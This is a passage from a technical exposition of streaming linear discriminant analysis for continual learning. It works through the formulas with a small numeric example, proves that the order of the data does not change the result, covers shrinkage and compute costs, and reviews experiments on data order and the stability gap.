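Hayes and Kanan leave out $\log \pi_k$, which treats all classes as equally common. Jučas and Pan (2026), in *Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning*, put SLDA on top of a random, untrained network and estimate $\pi_k$ from the class counts. Whether the term is included matters most just after a new class appears. With 10 examples of the new class and 1,300 of an old one, the term lowers the new class's score by $\log 130 \approx 4.9$ relative to the old one's. This is sensible if the new class really is rare, but a household robot's owner may well ask about the newest object first.

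### A four-point example

Take two features and two classes with two examples each:

- Class A: (0, 0) and (4, 2), with mean (2, 1).
- Class B: (0, 3) and (2, 3), with mean (1, 3).

A's examples deviate from their mean by $\pm(2, 1)$ and B's by $\pm(1, 0)$. Multiplying each deviation by its own transpose, adding the four results and dividing by four gives

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -4 \\ -4 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

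The weights and biases follow directly. The classes are equally common, so $\log \pi_k$ makes no difference here:

$$w_A = (0, 2), \quad b_A = -1, \qquad w_B = (-10, 26), \quad b_B = -34.$$

The point (−2, 0.4) has a score of $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$ for A and $20 + 10.4 - 34 = -3.6$ for B, so SLDA chooses A and assigns it a probability of 97%. A nearest class mean classifier would choose B, because B's mean is slightly nearer, at a distance of 3.97 compared with 4.04 for A's.

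The disagreement arises because the features vary a lot along one diagonal direction (variance 2.9) and very little across it (variance 0.086). Along the diagonal, the point is about equally far from both means. Across it, the point is 0.98 from A's mean and 1.25 from B's, and this difference matters a lot because the features vary so little in that direction. SLDA in effect rescales the space so that the spread is equal in all directions, then picks the nearest mean. The rescaled distance, $\sqrt{(z-\mu_k)^\top \Lambda (z-\mu_k)}$, is the Mahalanobis distance. Nearest class mean is the special case in which $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix.

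### Keeping the totals

Nothing in these formulas requires the learner to keep the examples. Jučas and Pan store a count $n_k$ and a sum of feature vectors $s_k$ for each class, plus a single second-moment matrix $M$ for all classes together. When an example $z$ with label $y$ arrives, the learner adds to each total:

$$n_y \leftarrow n_y + 1, \qquad s_y \leftarrow s_y + z, \qquad M \leftarrow M + z z^\top.$$

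With $N$ examples in all, it can compute everything that the classifier needs whenever someone asks for a prediction:

$$\mu_k = \frac{s_k}{n_k}, \qquad \pi_k = \frac{n_k}{N},$$
$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\left(M - \sum_k \frac{s_k s_k^\top}{n_k}\right).$$

In the example, $M$ ends as $\begin{pmatrix} 20 & 14 \\ 14 & 22 \end{pmatrix}$ and the sum to subtract is $\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 10 \\ 10 & 20 \end{pmatrix}$. The difference, divided by four, is the $\Sigma$ above.

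This version is easy to reason about but can be inaccurate on a computer. If a feature has a mean of 1,000 and a variance of 1, its squares are around 1,000,000, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven digits, so the subtraction leaves almost nothing reliable. It is safer to store the means and the within-class scatter $S = N\Sigma$ and to update those:

$$S \leftarrow S + \frac{n_y}{n_y+1}\,(z - \mu_y)(z-\mu_y)^\top,$$
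$$\mu_y \leftarrow \mu_y + \frac{z - \mu_y}{n_y + 1}, \qquad n_y \leftarrow n_y + 1.$$

Here $\mu_y$ and $n_y$ on the right are the values before the update. The factor $n_y/(n_y+1)$ has a simple origin. Write $\delta = z - \mu_y$ for the gap between the new example and the old mean. The mean moves by $\delta/(n_y+1)$, which leaves the new example $n_y\delta/(n_y+1)$ away from it and adds $n_y\,\delta\delta^\top/(n_y+1)^2$ to the scatter of the old examples. The two contributions add up to

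$$\frac{n_y^2 + n_y}{(n_y+1)^2}\,\delta\delta^\top = \frac{n_y}{n_y+1}\,\delta\delta^\top.$$

The factor is zero for the first example of a new class, since one example gives no information about spread. Likewise, in Pang and colleagues' method, a new class's first example leaves the within-class scatter unchanged.

They also derived an update for a whole chunk of examples, and Shah and colleagues adapted the idea to process batches in parallel. Because the totals are sums, two learners that use the same feature extractor can be merged by adding their totals, and a learner can remove an example it still has by subtracting that example's terms. Pang, Ban and colleagues proposed both operations for LDA in *Incremental and decremental LDA learning with applications* (2010). Removing an example from a network trained by gradient descent is much harder, because the example affects all the later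 steps.

### Why the order makes no difference

If the feature extractor is fixed, SLDA with the updates above has exactly the same weights and biases after $N$ labelled examples as LDA fitted to all $N$ at once, whatever order the examples came in. The proof has two steps.

First, $n_k$, $s_k$ and $M$ are sums with one term per example. Each term depends only on that example's features and label, not on the state of the learner, so reordering the stream does not change the sums.

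Second, the sums contain everything that joint LDA uses. Joint LDA computes the class means, the class frequencies and the scatter of each class around its mean. For class $k$, the scatter is

$$\sum_{i \in k} (z_i - \mu_k)(z_i-\mu_k)^\top = \sum_{i \in k} z_i z_i^\top - n_k \mu_k \mu_k^\top,$$

because $\sum_{i \in k} z_i = n_k\mu_k$. Adding this up over all classes gives $M - \sum_k s_k s_k^\top / n_k$, the same matrix that SLDA recovers from its totals. The means and frequencies also agree, and the same formulas then produce the same classifier. $\blacksquare$

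The result holds at every point in the stream, because the examples seen up to that point form a dataset of their own. It also does not depend on the Gaussian assumption. If the features are far from normal, SLDA may classify badly, but joint LDA would do equally badly. Rounding errors can cause tiny differences between the two.

Pang and colleagues saw this equivalence on a small dataset of iris flowers, where the directions found by their incremental method fluctuated during the stream but ended up identical to those from batch LDA. They then classified each example by its nearest neighbours among all the data presented so far, so their classifier still needed stored examples, which the linear scores used by Hayes and Kanan do not require.

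The first step of the proof requires a fixed extractor. If the extractor changes partway through the stream, the sums mix feature vectors from two different networks, and a single-pass learner cannot recompute the old vectors because it no longer has the images. SLDA is also equivalent only to joint LDA. If LDA on frozen features reaches 60% accuracy with all the data available, SLDA also reaches 60%, even if joint training of the whole network would reach 80%.

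### Hayes and Kanan's covariance update

Hayes and Kanan use a slightly different update for the covariance, and the proof does not cover it. With $t$ for the number of examples seen so far in all classes, their formula is

$$\Sigma_{t+1} = \frac{1}{t+1}\left(t\,\Sigma_t + \frac{t}{t+1}\,(z-\mu_y)(z-\mu_y)^\top\right).$$

The weight on the new deviation is $t/(t+1)$, where $t$ is the total count, whereas the exact update uses $n_y/(n_y+1)$, where $n_y$ is the class count. The cited source of the formula, Dasgupta and Hsu's *On-Line Estimation with the Multivariate Gaussian Distribution* (2007), concerns a single Gaussian, for which the two counts are equal. With several classes, the counts differ, most of all when a class is new.

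The paper does not say what mean a new class starts from, and with this formula the choice matters. Shah and colleagues, who build on the same method, start all means at zero. On that assumption, the four examples contribute as follows when A comes first:

| Example | Deviation from the class's old mean | Exact weight | Hayes and Kanan's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A: (4, 2) | (4, 2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
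| B: (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 0 | 2/3 |
| B: (2, 3) | (2, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The first B example does the most damage, because its entire distance from zero counts as spread within the class. The final covariance also depends on which class came first:

$$\text{A first: } \begin{pmatrix} 2.75 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{B first: } \begin{pmatrix} 3.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

This can change how a point is classified. Exact LDA assigns the point (−2, 0.4) to A. Streaming LDA does the same if B came first, but assigns the point to B if A came first.

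In longer streams the discrepancy is usually small. If every class has $n$ examples, the formula inflates the whole covariance by roughly $(\log n)/n$, which is under 1% for ImageNet's 1,300 images per class. This uniform inflation scales all the scores equally, so it does not change their ranking. Starting from zero also adds a non-uniform term, about $1/n$ of the average of $\mu_k\mu_k^\top$. At 1,300 images per class this term is minor unless the means are very large compared with the spread, but at ten images per class it is a tenth of that average. A learner that receives only a few examples of each class should therefore use the exact update, which needs no extra storage.

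### What "gradual forgetting" means here

Hayes and Kanan say SLDA resists forgetting because its class means are independent. They concede that the covariance changes over time and is sensitive to the order of the classes, but say this causes "at most, gradual forgetting".

With the exact update, the final model doesn't depend on the order of the data. But the covariance still changes during training, and a change caused by a new class can affect how well SLDA separates two old ones. If we add a third class with examples (10, 0) and (10, 4) to the four-point example, the means of A and B don't change. But the new class varies vertically, so vertical differences count for less under the shared covariance matrix, and SLDA now assigns the point (−2, 0.4) to B. If its true label is A, a test would count this as forgetting.

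Joint LDA on all six examples makes the same mistake, so the order of training did not cause it. The mistake comes from using one covariance matrix for classes with different spreads. A drop in a learner's accuracy on old classes can have either cause, and comparing the learner with joint LDA can show which one.

The change is gradual because each example has a small share in the average. If $a$ is the weight on the new deviation $\delta$, the exact update changes the covariance by

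$$\Sigma_{\text{new}} - \Sigma = \frac{a\,\delta\delta^\top - \Sigma}{N+1},$$

so a typical example changes it by about one part in $N$. A new class of 1,300 images that arrives after 100 classes of the same size makes up about 1% of the final estimate.

A small change in $\Sigma$ can still cause a large change in $\Lambda$, which the scores depend on. Suppose the old classes have a variance of 0.001 in some direction and the new class has a variance of 1. If the new class makes up 1% of the samples, it raises the pooled variance to about 0.011 and lowers the precision in that direction from 1,000 to about 90. If two old classes differed mainly in that direction, SLDA would separate them much less well. "At most gradual" is therefore a reasonable expectation when all classes have similar spreads, but the formulas don't guarantee it.

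Giving every example equal weight also makes SLDA slow to respond to real drift. After 1,000 examples of a class, the next one moves the class mean only about a thousandth of the way toward it. If the class then changes its appearance completely, another 1,000 examples bring the mean just halfway to its new position. The *SLDA* entry in the documentation of CapyMOA, a stream-learning library, warns that the method "does not gracefully forget" and may handle such drift poorly.

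### Shrinkage

The precision matrix exists only if the features vary in every direction. With $N$ examples in $K$ classes, the scatter matrix covers at most $N - K$ independent directions, because estimating each class mean removes one degree of freedom. ResNet-18 has 512 features, so the learner needs at least 513 examples of its first class before it can invert $\Sigma$. In the four-point example, the learner cannot invert $\Sigma$ until the last point arrives.

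Hayes and Kanan deal with this by shrinkage, which mixes in a little of the identity matrix before inverting:

$$\Lambda = \left[(1-\varepsilon)\Sigma + \varepsilon I\right]^{-1}, \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-4}.$$

A direction with variance $v$ then counts as having variance $(1-\varepsilon)v + \varepsilon$. Directions with ordinary variance barely change, while a direction with no variation so far gets a variance of 0.0001 instead of zero. Its precision of 10,000 is still very high, so early in a stream SLDA may rely heavily on directions that look constant only because few examples have arrived.

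More shrinkage makes SLDA more like nearest class mean, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ the two are identical. In the four-point example, the point (−2, 0.4) switches from A to B when $\varepsilon$ passes about 0.74. An intermediate value can help when data are scarce, because a noisy estimate of $\Sigma$ may be worse than a crude one.

The effect of $\varepsilon$ depends on feature scale. If the extractor's output has 512 entries and unit length, the average variance per entry is at most 1/512, or about 0.002, so $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ is at least 5% of that variance. For features with variances around 1, the same value is negligible. Researchers nevertheless often keep the default when they change extractors. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Randomized Representations in Online Continual Graph Learning* (2025), for example, classifies graph nodes instead of photographs but uses Hayes and Kanan's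 formulas and their value of $\varepsilon$ unchanged. CapyMOA's default ridge term is $10^{-6}$. Jučas and Pan use $\Sigma + \lambda I$, which for $\lambda = \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ equals Hayes and Kanan's matrix up to a scale factor. The equivalence with joint LDA holds for any of these choices, provided that the joint version uses the same one.

### Fixed or updated covariance

The learner can also estimate the covariance during base initialisation and keep it fixed during the stream. It then inverts the matrix only once, and each new example changes only its own class's mean, weights and bias. Adding a class can still move some inputs from an old class to the new one, but it cannot change how the old classes compare with each other. *Learning After Model Deployment* (2025) uses this version in a system that detects and learns new classes while in use, and concludes that it has no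 catastrophic forgetting.

A fixed covariance matrix describes only the base classes. If those are all vehicles, the matrix may give low weight to features that vary a lot among vehicles but would separate birds well. Hayes and Kanan initialise the covariance with a method that chooses the amount of shrinkage from the data, then compare keeping it fixed with updating it. Updating hardly helped on ImageNet, where the base data covered 100 categories. It helped more on CORe50, where the base data consisted of 1,200 frames, which covered only two of the ten categories when the categories arrived one after another.

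Using a poor covariance estimate can give worse results than using almost no covariance information. In a further CORe50 experiment, Hayes and Kanan filled the starting matrix with ones instead of estimating it. After shrinkage, the inverse of this matrix nearly ignores the average entry of a feature vector and treats all other directions alike. If the matrix is then kept fixed, the classifier is close to a nearest class mean classifier on feature vectors with their average entry subtracted. When the categories arrived in sequence, with the frames shuffled within each, this version had an Omega-all of 0.967, compared with 0.916 for a fixed covariance estimated from the first two categories. Hayes and Kanan suggest that the estimated matrix overfits those two categories.

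They also suggest estimating the matrix from a large collection of unlabelled images, rather than from the base classes alone. But without labels, the learner cannot subtract the class means, so the estimate would include the differences between classes as well as the spread within them.

The example program *deep_slda.py* (Hayes, 2021), written for the continual learning library Avalanche, updates the covariance by default and starts streaming from pre-trained weights. It prints a warning that this differs from the published method, which has a base initialisation stage. A result labelled "SLDA" may therefore come from a fixed or an updated covariance, and from a model with or without base initialisation.

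### Storage and computation

SLDA's memory use depends on the number of features $d$ and the number of classes $K$, not on the length of the stream. It stores $d^2$ numbers for the covariance, $Kd$ for the class means, and one count per class. For ResNet-18's 512 features, the covariance takes about 1 megabyte at 32-bit precision, which matches Hayes and Kanan's figure of 0.001 gigabytes. That figure leaves out the means, which take another 2 megabytes for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. An ordinary softmax head also stores $Kd$ weights, so SLDA's extra memory is mainly the covariance.

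Storing a separate covariance matrix for each of $K$ classes with $d$ features would take $Kd^2$ numbers. Rao and colleagues estimate that this would require over 4.5 gigabytes for 1,000 classes and 768 features in 64-bit arithmetic, about a thousand times as much as one shared matrix. For SLDA itself, the number of features is the more serious limit, since the shared matrix alone would take 400 megabytes in 32-bit arithmetic with 10,000 features.

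Adding an example to the totals takes on the order of $d^2$ operations, almost all of them for the covariance. Shah and colleagues point out that this amount of computation does not depend on the number of classes. Turning the totals into a classifier takes far more computation, because inverting the matrix takes on the order of $d^3$ operations and multiplying it by every class mean takes another $Kd^2$. A learner that updates its covariance must do this before its predictions can use the new data, but if predictions are rare, it can wait until one is needed. In Pang and colleagues' face experiment, recomputing the discriminant directions after each of 500 images took about 600 times as long as computing them once.

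For a learner that must predict after every example, there is a cheaper exact method. One example changes the scatter by $a\,\delta\delta^\top$, a matrix of rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single vector. If $P$ is the inverse of the old scatter matrix, the new inverse is

$$P_{\text{new}} = P - \frac{a\,(P\delta)(P\delta)^\top}{1 + a\,\delta \cdot P\delta}.$$

Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025) apply this formula, which they credit to Bartlett, to SLDA in *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*. They note that the reference code recomputes the inverse whenever the statistics change.

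Suppose a third A example, (2, 4), joins the four original points. Then $\delta = (0, 3)$ and $a = 2/3$. The old inverse is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1 \\ -1 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

so $P\delta = (-3, 7.5)$ and the denominator is $1 + \tfrac23 \cdot 22.5 = 16$. The formula gives

$$P_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.125 & -0.0625 \\ -0.0625 & 0.15625 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is exactly the inverse of the new scatter matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 4 \\ 4 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$. The same correction updates each class's weights and bias without another full multiplication by the matrix.

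The approximate operation counts, ignoring constant factors, are as follows:

| Operation | Order of cost | 512 features, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Add one example to the totals | $d^2$ | 0.26 million |
| Rebuild the whole classifier | $d^3 + Kd^2$ | 396 million |
| Update the classifier by the rank-one formula | $d^2 + Kd$ | 0.77 million |
| Classify one input | $Kd$ | 0.51 million |

The rank-one method saves a factor of $d$, here 512, but it doesn't fit Hayes and Kanan's shrinkage exactly. Their regularised matrix is proportional to

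$$S + \frac{\varepsilon N}{1-\varepsilon}\, I,$$

so the identity part grows with every example and changes all $d$ directions at once. A learner can avoid this by starting $S$ at $\lambda I$ and never adding to that term. The amount of shrinkage then fades in proportion to $1/N$, which is reasonable, since the estimate of the covariance becomes more reliable as examples accumulate.

With very many classes, prediction becomes the bottleneck. Shah and colleagues, who worked with up to 81,000 classes, first use a fast approximate search to find the tenth of the classes whose means are nearest to the input, then compute SLDA scores only for those. This can miss the right class if its mean is not among the nearest in ordinary distance. In the four-point example, a shortlist of one class would contain only B, although SLDA predicts A.

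The covariance matrix is also difficult to use on some hardware. Loihi 2, an experimental Intel chip modelled loosely on the brain, saves energy by letting each connection learn only from signals available there. Hajizada and colleagues point out that such local operations cannot maintain a full covariance matrix shared across classes, so they designed a classifier for the chip that stores only prototypes, which are typical feature vectors for each class.

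## Experiments that change only the order of the data

SLDA's running totals are the same whatever order the examples arrive in, so sorting a stream by class should barely affect its accuracy. Hayes and Kanan tested this by giving several learners the same video frames in four different orders.

### The same videos in four orders

All the learners start from the same prepared ResNet-18. On ImageNet, Hayes and Kanan stream the dataset category by category and measure top-5 accuracy after every 100 categories. For CORe50, they start from a network trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it on the 1,200 base frames. They test after every 1,200 frames and average the results over ten permutations of each order:

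- Shuffled: all frames in random order.
- By category: one category at a time, with the frames shuffled within it.
- By object: whole videos, one object after another, so that categories recur.
- By category and object: whole videos, one category at a time.

The simplest alternative to SLDA is fine-tuning, which trains either the output layer or the whole network by gradient descent in a single pass through the stream. ExStream, an earlier streaming method, trains only the output layer and stores up to 20 feature vectors per class. When a class's store is full, ExStream merges the two most similar vectors to make room. After each new example, it takes one gradient step on all the stored vectors.

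iCaRL, a well-known replay method from 2017, learns a batch of classes at a time and trains the whole network, with many passes over each batch. It stores 20 images per class and replays them. An extra loss term, called distillation, keeps the network's outputs close to those of its previous version. To classify an input, iCaRL finds the nearest class mean, which it computes from the stored images. End-to-End is a variant with an ordinary output layer and more heavily altered copies of the stored images. Neither can run on a stream in which categories recur.

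The table gives the Omega-all scores, where 1 matches a network trained offline on all the data so far:

| Learner | ImageNet, by category | CORe50, shuffled | CORe50, by category | CORe50, by object | CORe50, by category and object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, output layer | 0.146 | 0.975 | 0.340 | 0.916 | 0.341 |
| Fine-tuning, whole network | 0.121 | 0.923 | 0.334 | 0.287 | 0.334 |
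| ExStream | 0.569 | 0.953 | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.854 |
| SLDA, updated covariance | 0.752 | 0.976 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.959 |
| iCaRL | 0.692 | – | 0.839 | – | 0.845 |
| End-to-End | 0.780 | – | – | – | – |
| Output layer trained offline | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.954 | 0.966 | 0.955 |

On shuffled frames, fine-tuning the output layer scores 0.975 and SLDA 0.976. An output layer trained offline, with 40 passes over the data, scores only slightly higher, so with good features one pass is enough for either method. Sorting the frames by category lowers fine-tuning to 0.340 but SLDA only to 0.958. The frames and the number of passes are the same in both orders, so the order must cause nearly all of fine-tuning's drop in score.

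The features also differ slightly between the shuffled test and the orders sorted by category, because in the sorted orders the 1,200 frames used to prepare the extractor come from only two categories. The offline output layer, which uses the same features and cannot forget, drops by 0.025. The change in features could therefore explain all of SLDA's drop, but very little of fine-tuning's drop of 0.635.

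A learner that recognises only the newest category would score close to 0.340. Relative to a perfect offline model, it would score 1/2, 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and 1/10 at the five test points, an average of 0.23. If it still recognised both categories at the first test, which is plausible because the base data covered them, the average would be 0.33.

Ordering the data by object separates damage to the output layer from damage to the feature extractor. Categories recur in this order, so the output layer gets regular corrections, and fine-tuning it on a frozen extractor scores 0.916. If the whole network keeps training, the score falls to 0.287. Hayes and Kanan write that fine-tuning performed well in this order, but their results show this only for the frozen extractor. Long runs of nearly identical frames seem to damage the extractor even when the classes return, as the hidden-layer term in the gradient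 calculation would suggest.

### What the frozen features cost on ImageNet

ImageNet is a harder test, since SLDA has to separate 1,000 categories with features learned from 100. Fine-tuning the output layer scores 0.146, and SLDA scores 0.752. The offline output layer, which uses the same frozen features but trains on all the data with many passes, scores 0.853. The frozen features therefore account for about 0.147 of SLDA's shortfall from 1, and the SLDA head accounts for the other 0.101.

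Forgetting can account for very little of that 0.101, because SLDA is almost equivalent to LDA fitted to all the data at once, and further passes would only add the same terms to its totals again. The loss comes from LDA's assumptions, mainly that all 1,000 classes share one covariance matrix. On CORe50, which has ten categories, the SLDA head causes no measurable loss, and it even scores 0.004 above the offline output layer in both orders sorted by category.

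ExStream uses the same features as SLDA and also makes a single pass, but scores only 0.569 on ImageNet. It summarises the roughly 1,300 images in each class as 20 stored vectors, and gradient training has to use these vectors to find the boundaries between 1,000 classes. On CORe50, a much smaller problem, it scores within about 0.1 of SLDA in every order.

SLDA differs from iCaRL and End-to-End in several ways at once. Both of those methods train the extractor, loop over each batch and store about 20,000 images by the end of ImageNet, so they have far more resources than SLDA. SLDA still beats iCaRL by 0.060 on ImageNet and by more than 0.11 on CORe50. End-to-End has a higher average than SLDA on ImageNet, but its developers supplied the figures because Hayes and Kanan could not run it.

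These competing methods are now old. *CIFNet* (2025) reports that newer replay methods consistently beat iCaRL on CIFAR-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet and CORe50. Freezing the extractor was still competitive. CIFNet, which has a frozen extractor and a head computed in closed form, had the highest average accuracy on CORe50, where several methods that did well on the other two datasets fared worse. The best method on CIFAR-100, however, kept training its extractor.

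### With and without task labels

Hayes and Kanan also compared SLDA with four methods that penalise changes to important weights, and with A-GEM, which uses stored examples to block updates that would raise the loss on old tasks. The CORe50 categories arrived in pairs, and Hayes and Kanan let SLDA use task labels, which ruled out all categories outside the test image's pair.

| Learner | With task labels | Without task labels |
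|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.893 | 0.413 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 0.895 | 0.417 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 0.897 | 0.415 |
| Riemannian Walk | 0.903 | 0.410 |
| A-GEM | 0.925 | 0.417 |
| SLDA, updated covariance | 0.989 | 0.958 |

These figures are for frames shuffled within each category, and whole videos gave nearly the same results. The four penalty methods differ in how they decide which weights matter, but their scores without labels are within 0.007 of each other. All four probably fail because, as with digits learned in pairs, the network never trains on categories from different pairs together.

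The scores with labels are also weaker evidence of the penalties' effect than they seem. With labels, each decision is between two categories, so guessing would give about half the offline accuracy. Hayes and Kanan do not report how unprotected fine-tuning does with labels, so the test cannot show how much of the 0.9 the penalties contributed.

### The cost of a single pass

On CORe50, a single pass hardly reduced accuracy because the feature extractor was already trained on ImageNet. The loss is much larger when a network has to learn its features from the stream. In *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2021) trained a small ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-100. It reached 19.8% accuracy after one pass and 28.3% with about twice the computation. The images were shuffled, so forgetting due to sorted classes cannot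 explain the 19.8% figure.

They then sorted the classes into 20 groups and added replay, with 100 stored images per class. Accuracy was again 19.8%, the same as after a single pass over shuffled data, so this result alone doesn't show that forgetting explains all of the low accuracy. However, the two runs used different amounts of computation. Compared with the shuffled run that used equal computation, the sorted run was 8.5 points less accurate.

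Soutif-Cormerais, Cossu and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning*, separated the two effects more carefully. They compared nine methods, most of them based on replay, on CIFAR-100 and on a 200-class dataset of small ImageNet pictures. Images arrived ten at a time, and the network could take several training steps on each group before moving on. For reference, they ran ordinary replay on a shuffled stream. At the end, they also froze each network's extractor and trained a new linear head on all the data. This procedure, called linear probing, measures the quality of the features separately from the head.

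| CIFAR-100 | Final accuracy | Accuracy with a new head |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, shuffled stream | 35.3% | 45.8% |
| Replay, classes in 20 groups | 28.2% | 44.9% |
| A-GEM, classes in 20 groups | 3.1% | 18.7% |

Sorting the classes lowered replay's final accuracy by 7.1 points but its feature quality by only 0.9 points, so the head was the weak part. A new head raised accuracy by 10.5 points even on the shuffled stream, so much of the weakness came from too little training. On the sorted stream, a new head raised accuracy by 16.7 points, and the extra 6.2 points are roughly the damage that sorting did to the head.

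Two other results suggest underfitting. When Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues scored old classes only against classes that had arrived by the same point, accuracy on the old classes tended to improve during later training. With 8,000 stored images, replaying 118 at each step instead of 10 raised final accuracy from 34.9% to 43.0%. Many more elaborate methods did no better than plain replay with good settings.

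*Forgetting, Ignorance or Myopia* (2024) argues that forgetting is a less pressing problem than "myopia", in which a network trained on only a few classes at a time learns features that separate those classes and little else. The probing results suggest that myopia depends on whether the network is trained with replay. Features learned with replay were nearly as good as those learned on a shuffled stream, while those learned with A-GEM, which uses its stored images only to restrict the updates, were far worse.

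Recent studies have found the same contrast between learning features from the stream and starting with good ones. *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 published methods in a single pass with ten images per step. On CIFAR-100, elastic weight consolidation ended at 5.3% accuracy and iCaRL at 16.2%, while RanPAC, which fits a closed-form linear head to features from a large pre-trained network, reached 88.1%. Li and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to underfitting. But the network and its prior training differed along with the method, so these results don't show how much the closed-form head contributed.

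*Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026) gives more direct evidence about the head, since the methods it compares all start from pre-trained networks. In its one-pass test, gradient-based methods underfitted, while its closed-form method lost very little accuracy compared with ordinary training. The small loss is expected from the algebra, because all the totals used to compute a closed-form head can be collected in one pass.

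### Temporary collapse when new classes arrive

Most studies up to about 2021 tested a network only after it had finished learning each group of classes, so they missed what happened in between. Caccia and colleagues studied the moment a new group arrives. At first, the feature extractor places images of the new classes among those of the old ones. The training loss then pushes the two apart, moving the old classes' features a long way in only a few steps. With a large replay store the network slowly recovers, but with a small one much of the forgetting is permanent.

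ER-ACE reduces forgetting by changing one detail of the softmax loss. For incoming images, the softmax includes only the classes present in the current batch, so training on an image of a new class B no longer lowers the score of an old class A. The network learns to distinguish A from B later, from replayed images, for which the softmax includes all classes. On CIFAR-100, this change raised accuracy from 19.8% to 25.8% with no extra computation.

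ER-ACE's gain over plain replay depends on how plain replay is trained. In the 2023 evaluation, where plain replay had better settings and more training steps, ER-ACE scored 29.9% and plain replay 28.2%.

De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested networks after every training step and named the temporary collapse the "stability gap". In one experiment, a network with replay learned 100 ImageNet classes in 20 groups and ended with an average accuracy of 32.9%. The lowest accuracy that each earlier group fell to was 0.5% on average, so at some point the network had lost almost everything about a typical old group, although it later relearned part of it. When they tested only every 1,000 steps, the average minimum was 3.6%, so infrequent tests miss the deepest drops.

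The collapse is worse when the new data is less like the old. De Lange and colleagues trained a network on three copies of a handwritten-digit dataset, each rotated further than the last. When they increased the rotation between copies from 10° to 80°, final accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

They explain the gap by comparing two gradients, one from the new data and one from the method that protects the old. When a new group arrives, the network already fits its stored images well, so replay produces almost no gradient and the first steps follow the new data alone. Once these steps have damaged accuracy on the old classes, the replay gradient grows and the network relearns them. Weight penalties have the same flaw, since a penalty on moving away from the old weights is exactly zero until the weights have moved.

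In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) let a network train on all earlier data as well as the new data. Accuracy on the first task still dropped sharply each time training switched to a new task. The cause must therefore lie in the path that training takes from the old weights to the new ones. Other research suggests that a smoother path usually exists. Hess and colleagues tried to make training follow one by combining replay with restrictions on the gradient, but they found no clear and consistent benefit.

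Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, traced most of the gap to the network's linear head. They trained ResNet-18 with replay and compared the linear head with a nearest-class-mean classifier on the same features. They measured the gap as the largest fall in accuracy on an old group, as a share of its accuracy before the new group arrived. On CIFAR-100 in five groups, the gap was 54% with the linear head and 24% with class means computed from the current group and the stored images. Computing the means from all past images reduced it to 14%.

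Final accuracy rose too, from 25.5% with the linear head to 35.2% with means from stored images. Łapacz and colleagues trained these networks for 100 passes over each group and tested them only once per pass, so the true drops may have been larger.

SLDA removes both sources of this gap, because its extractor does not change and it computes its head directly rather than iteratively. A new class might still disturb the old ones briefly, because its mean is at first based on very few examples. But noise in a mean usually moves it away from other inputs. With $d$ features and $n$ examples of the new class, this noise raises the expected squared Mahalanobis distance from any other input to the mean by $d/n$, which is 512 for ResNet-18 after one example. SLDA is therefore more likely to miss the new class at first than to mistake images of old classes for it. Hayes and Kanan tested on CORe50 only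 every 1,200 frames, which is too rarely to check this.

### Later work on the stability gap

Research in 2025 and 2026 has confirmed the gap in new settings and reduced it, but not eliminated it. In *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025) found the gap with three common training algorithms, even when they kept all the old data. They reduced it by temporarily scaling up the weights' effect when errors were unexpectedly large. They also cite a 2024 study in which the gap appeared even though every task came from the same distribution, so the gap does not require a change in the data distribution.

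Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, extended the finding to agents that learn by trial and error. The agents learned to balance a pole in three versions of a simulation that differed only in how they encoded the pole's state. All four algorithms lost performance on earlier versions after at least one switch, although they kept training on every version they had seen. For two of the algorithms, networks halfway between the old and new weights performed well, so a path without the drop existed, but training did not follow it. For the other two, performance also dropped along the straight line between the old and new weights.

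Two papers change how training handles the switch to a new task. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gradually raises the weight of the new task's examples from zero, which made the temporary drop much smaller than a sudden switch did. A strict single-pass learner that did this would largely waste the first examples of each new class. *STABLE* (2026) describes a training algorithm that restrains the network's weights more strongly just after a switch. Networks trained with it retained substantially more than those trained with Adam, a standard algorithm.

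It is less clear how much the temporary collapse affects final accuracy. *STABLE* treats it as a major source of forgetting. But in the 2023 evaluation on CIFAR-100, a replay method with a nearest class mean classifier was much more stable than plain replay, yet the two finished at 28.3% and 28.2%. Whether or not the collapse lowers final accuracy, it is a problem for a robot that has to answer questions while it learns.

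### How natural streams differ

A stream sorted by class is close to a worst case for gradient training, because each class arrives in one block and never returns. A household robot, by contrast, sees cups every day. On CORe50, letting categories recur was enough to raise the score for fine-tuning the output layer from about 0.34 to 0.92, which makes SLDA's advantage much smaller.

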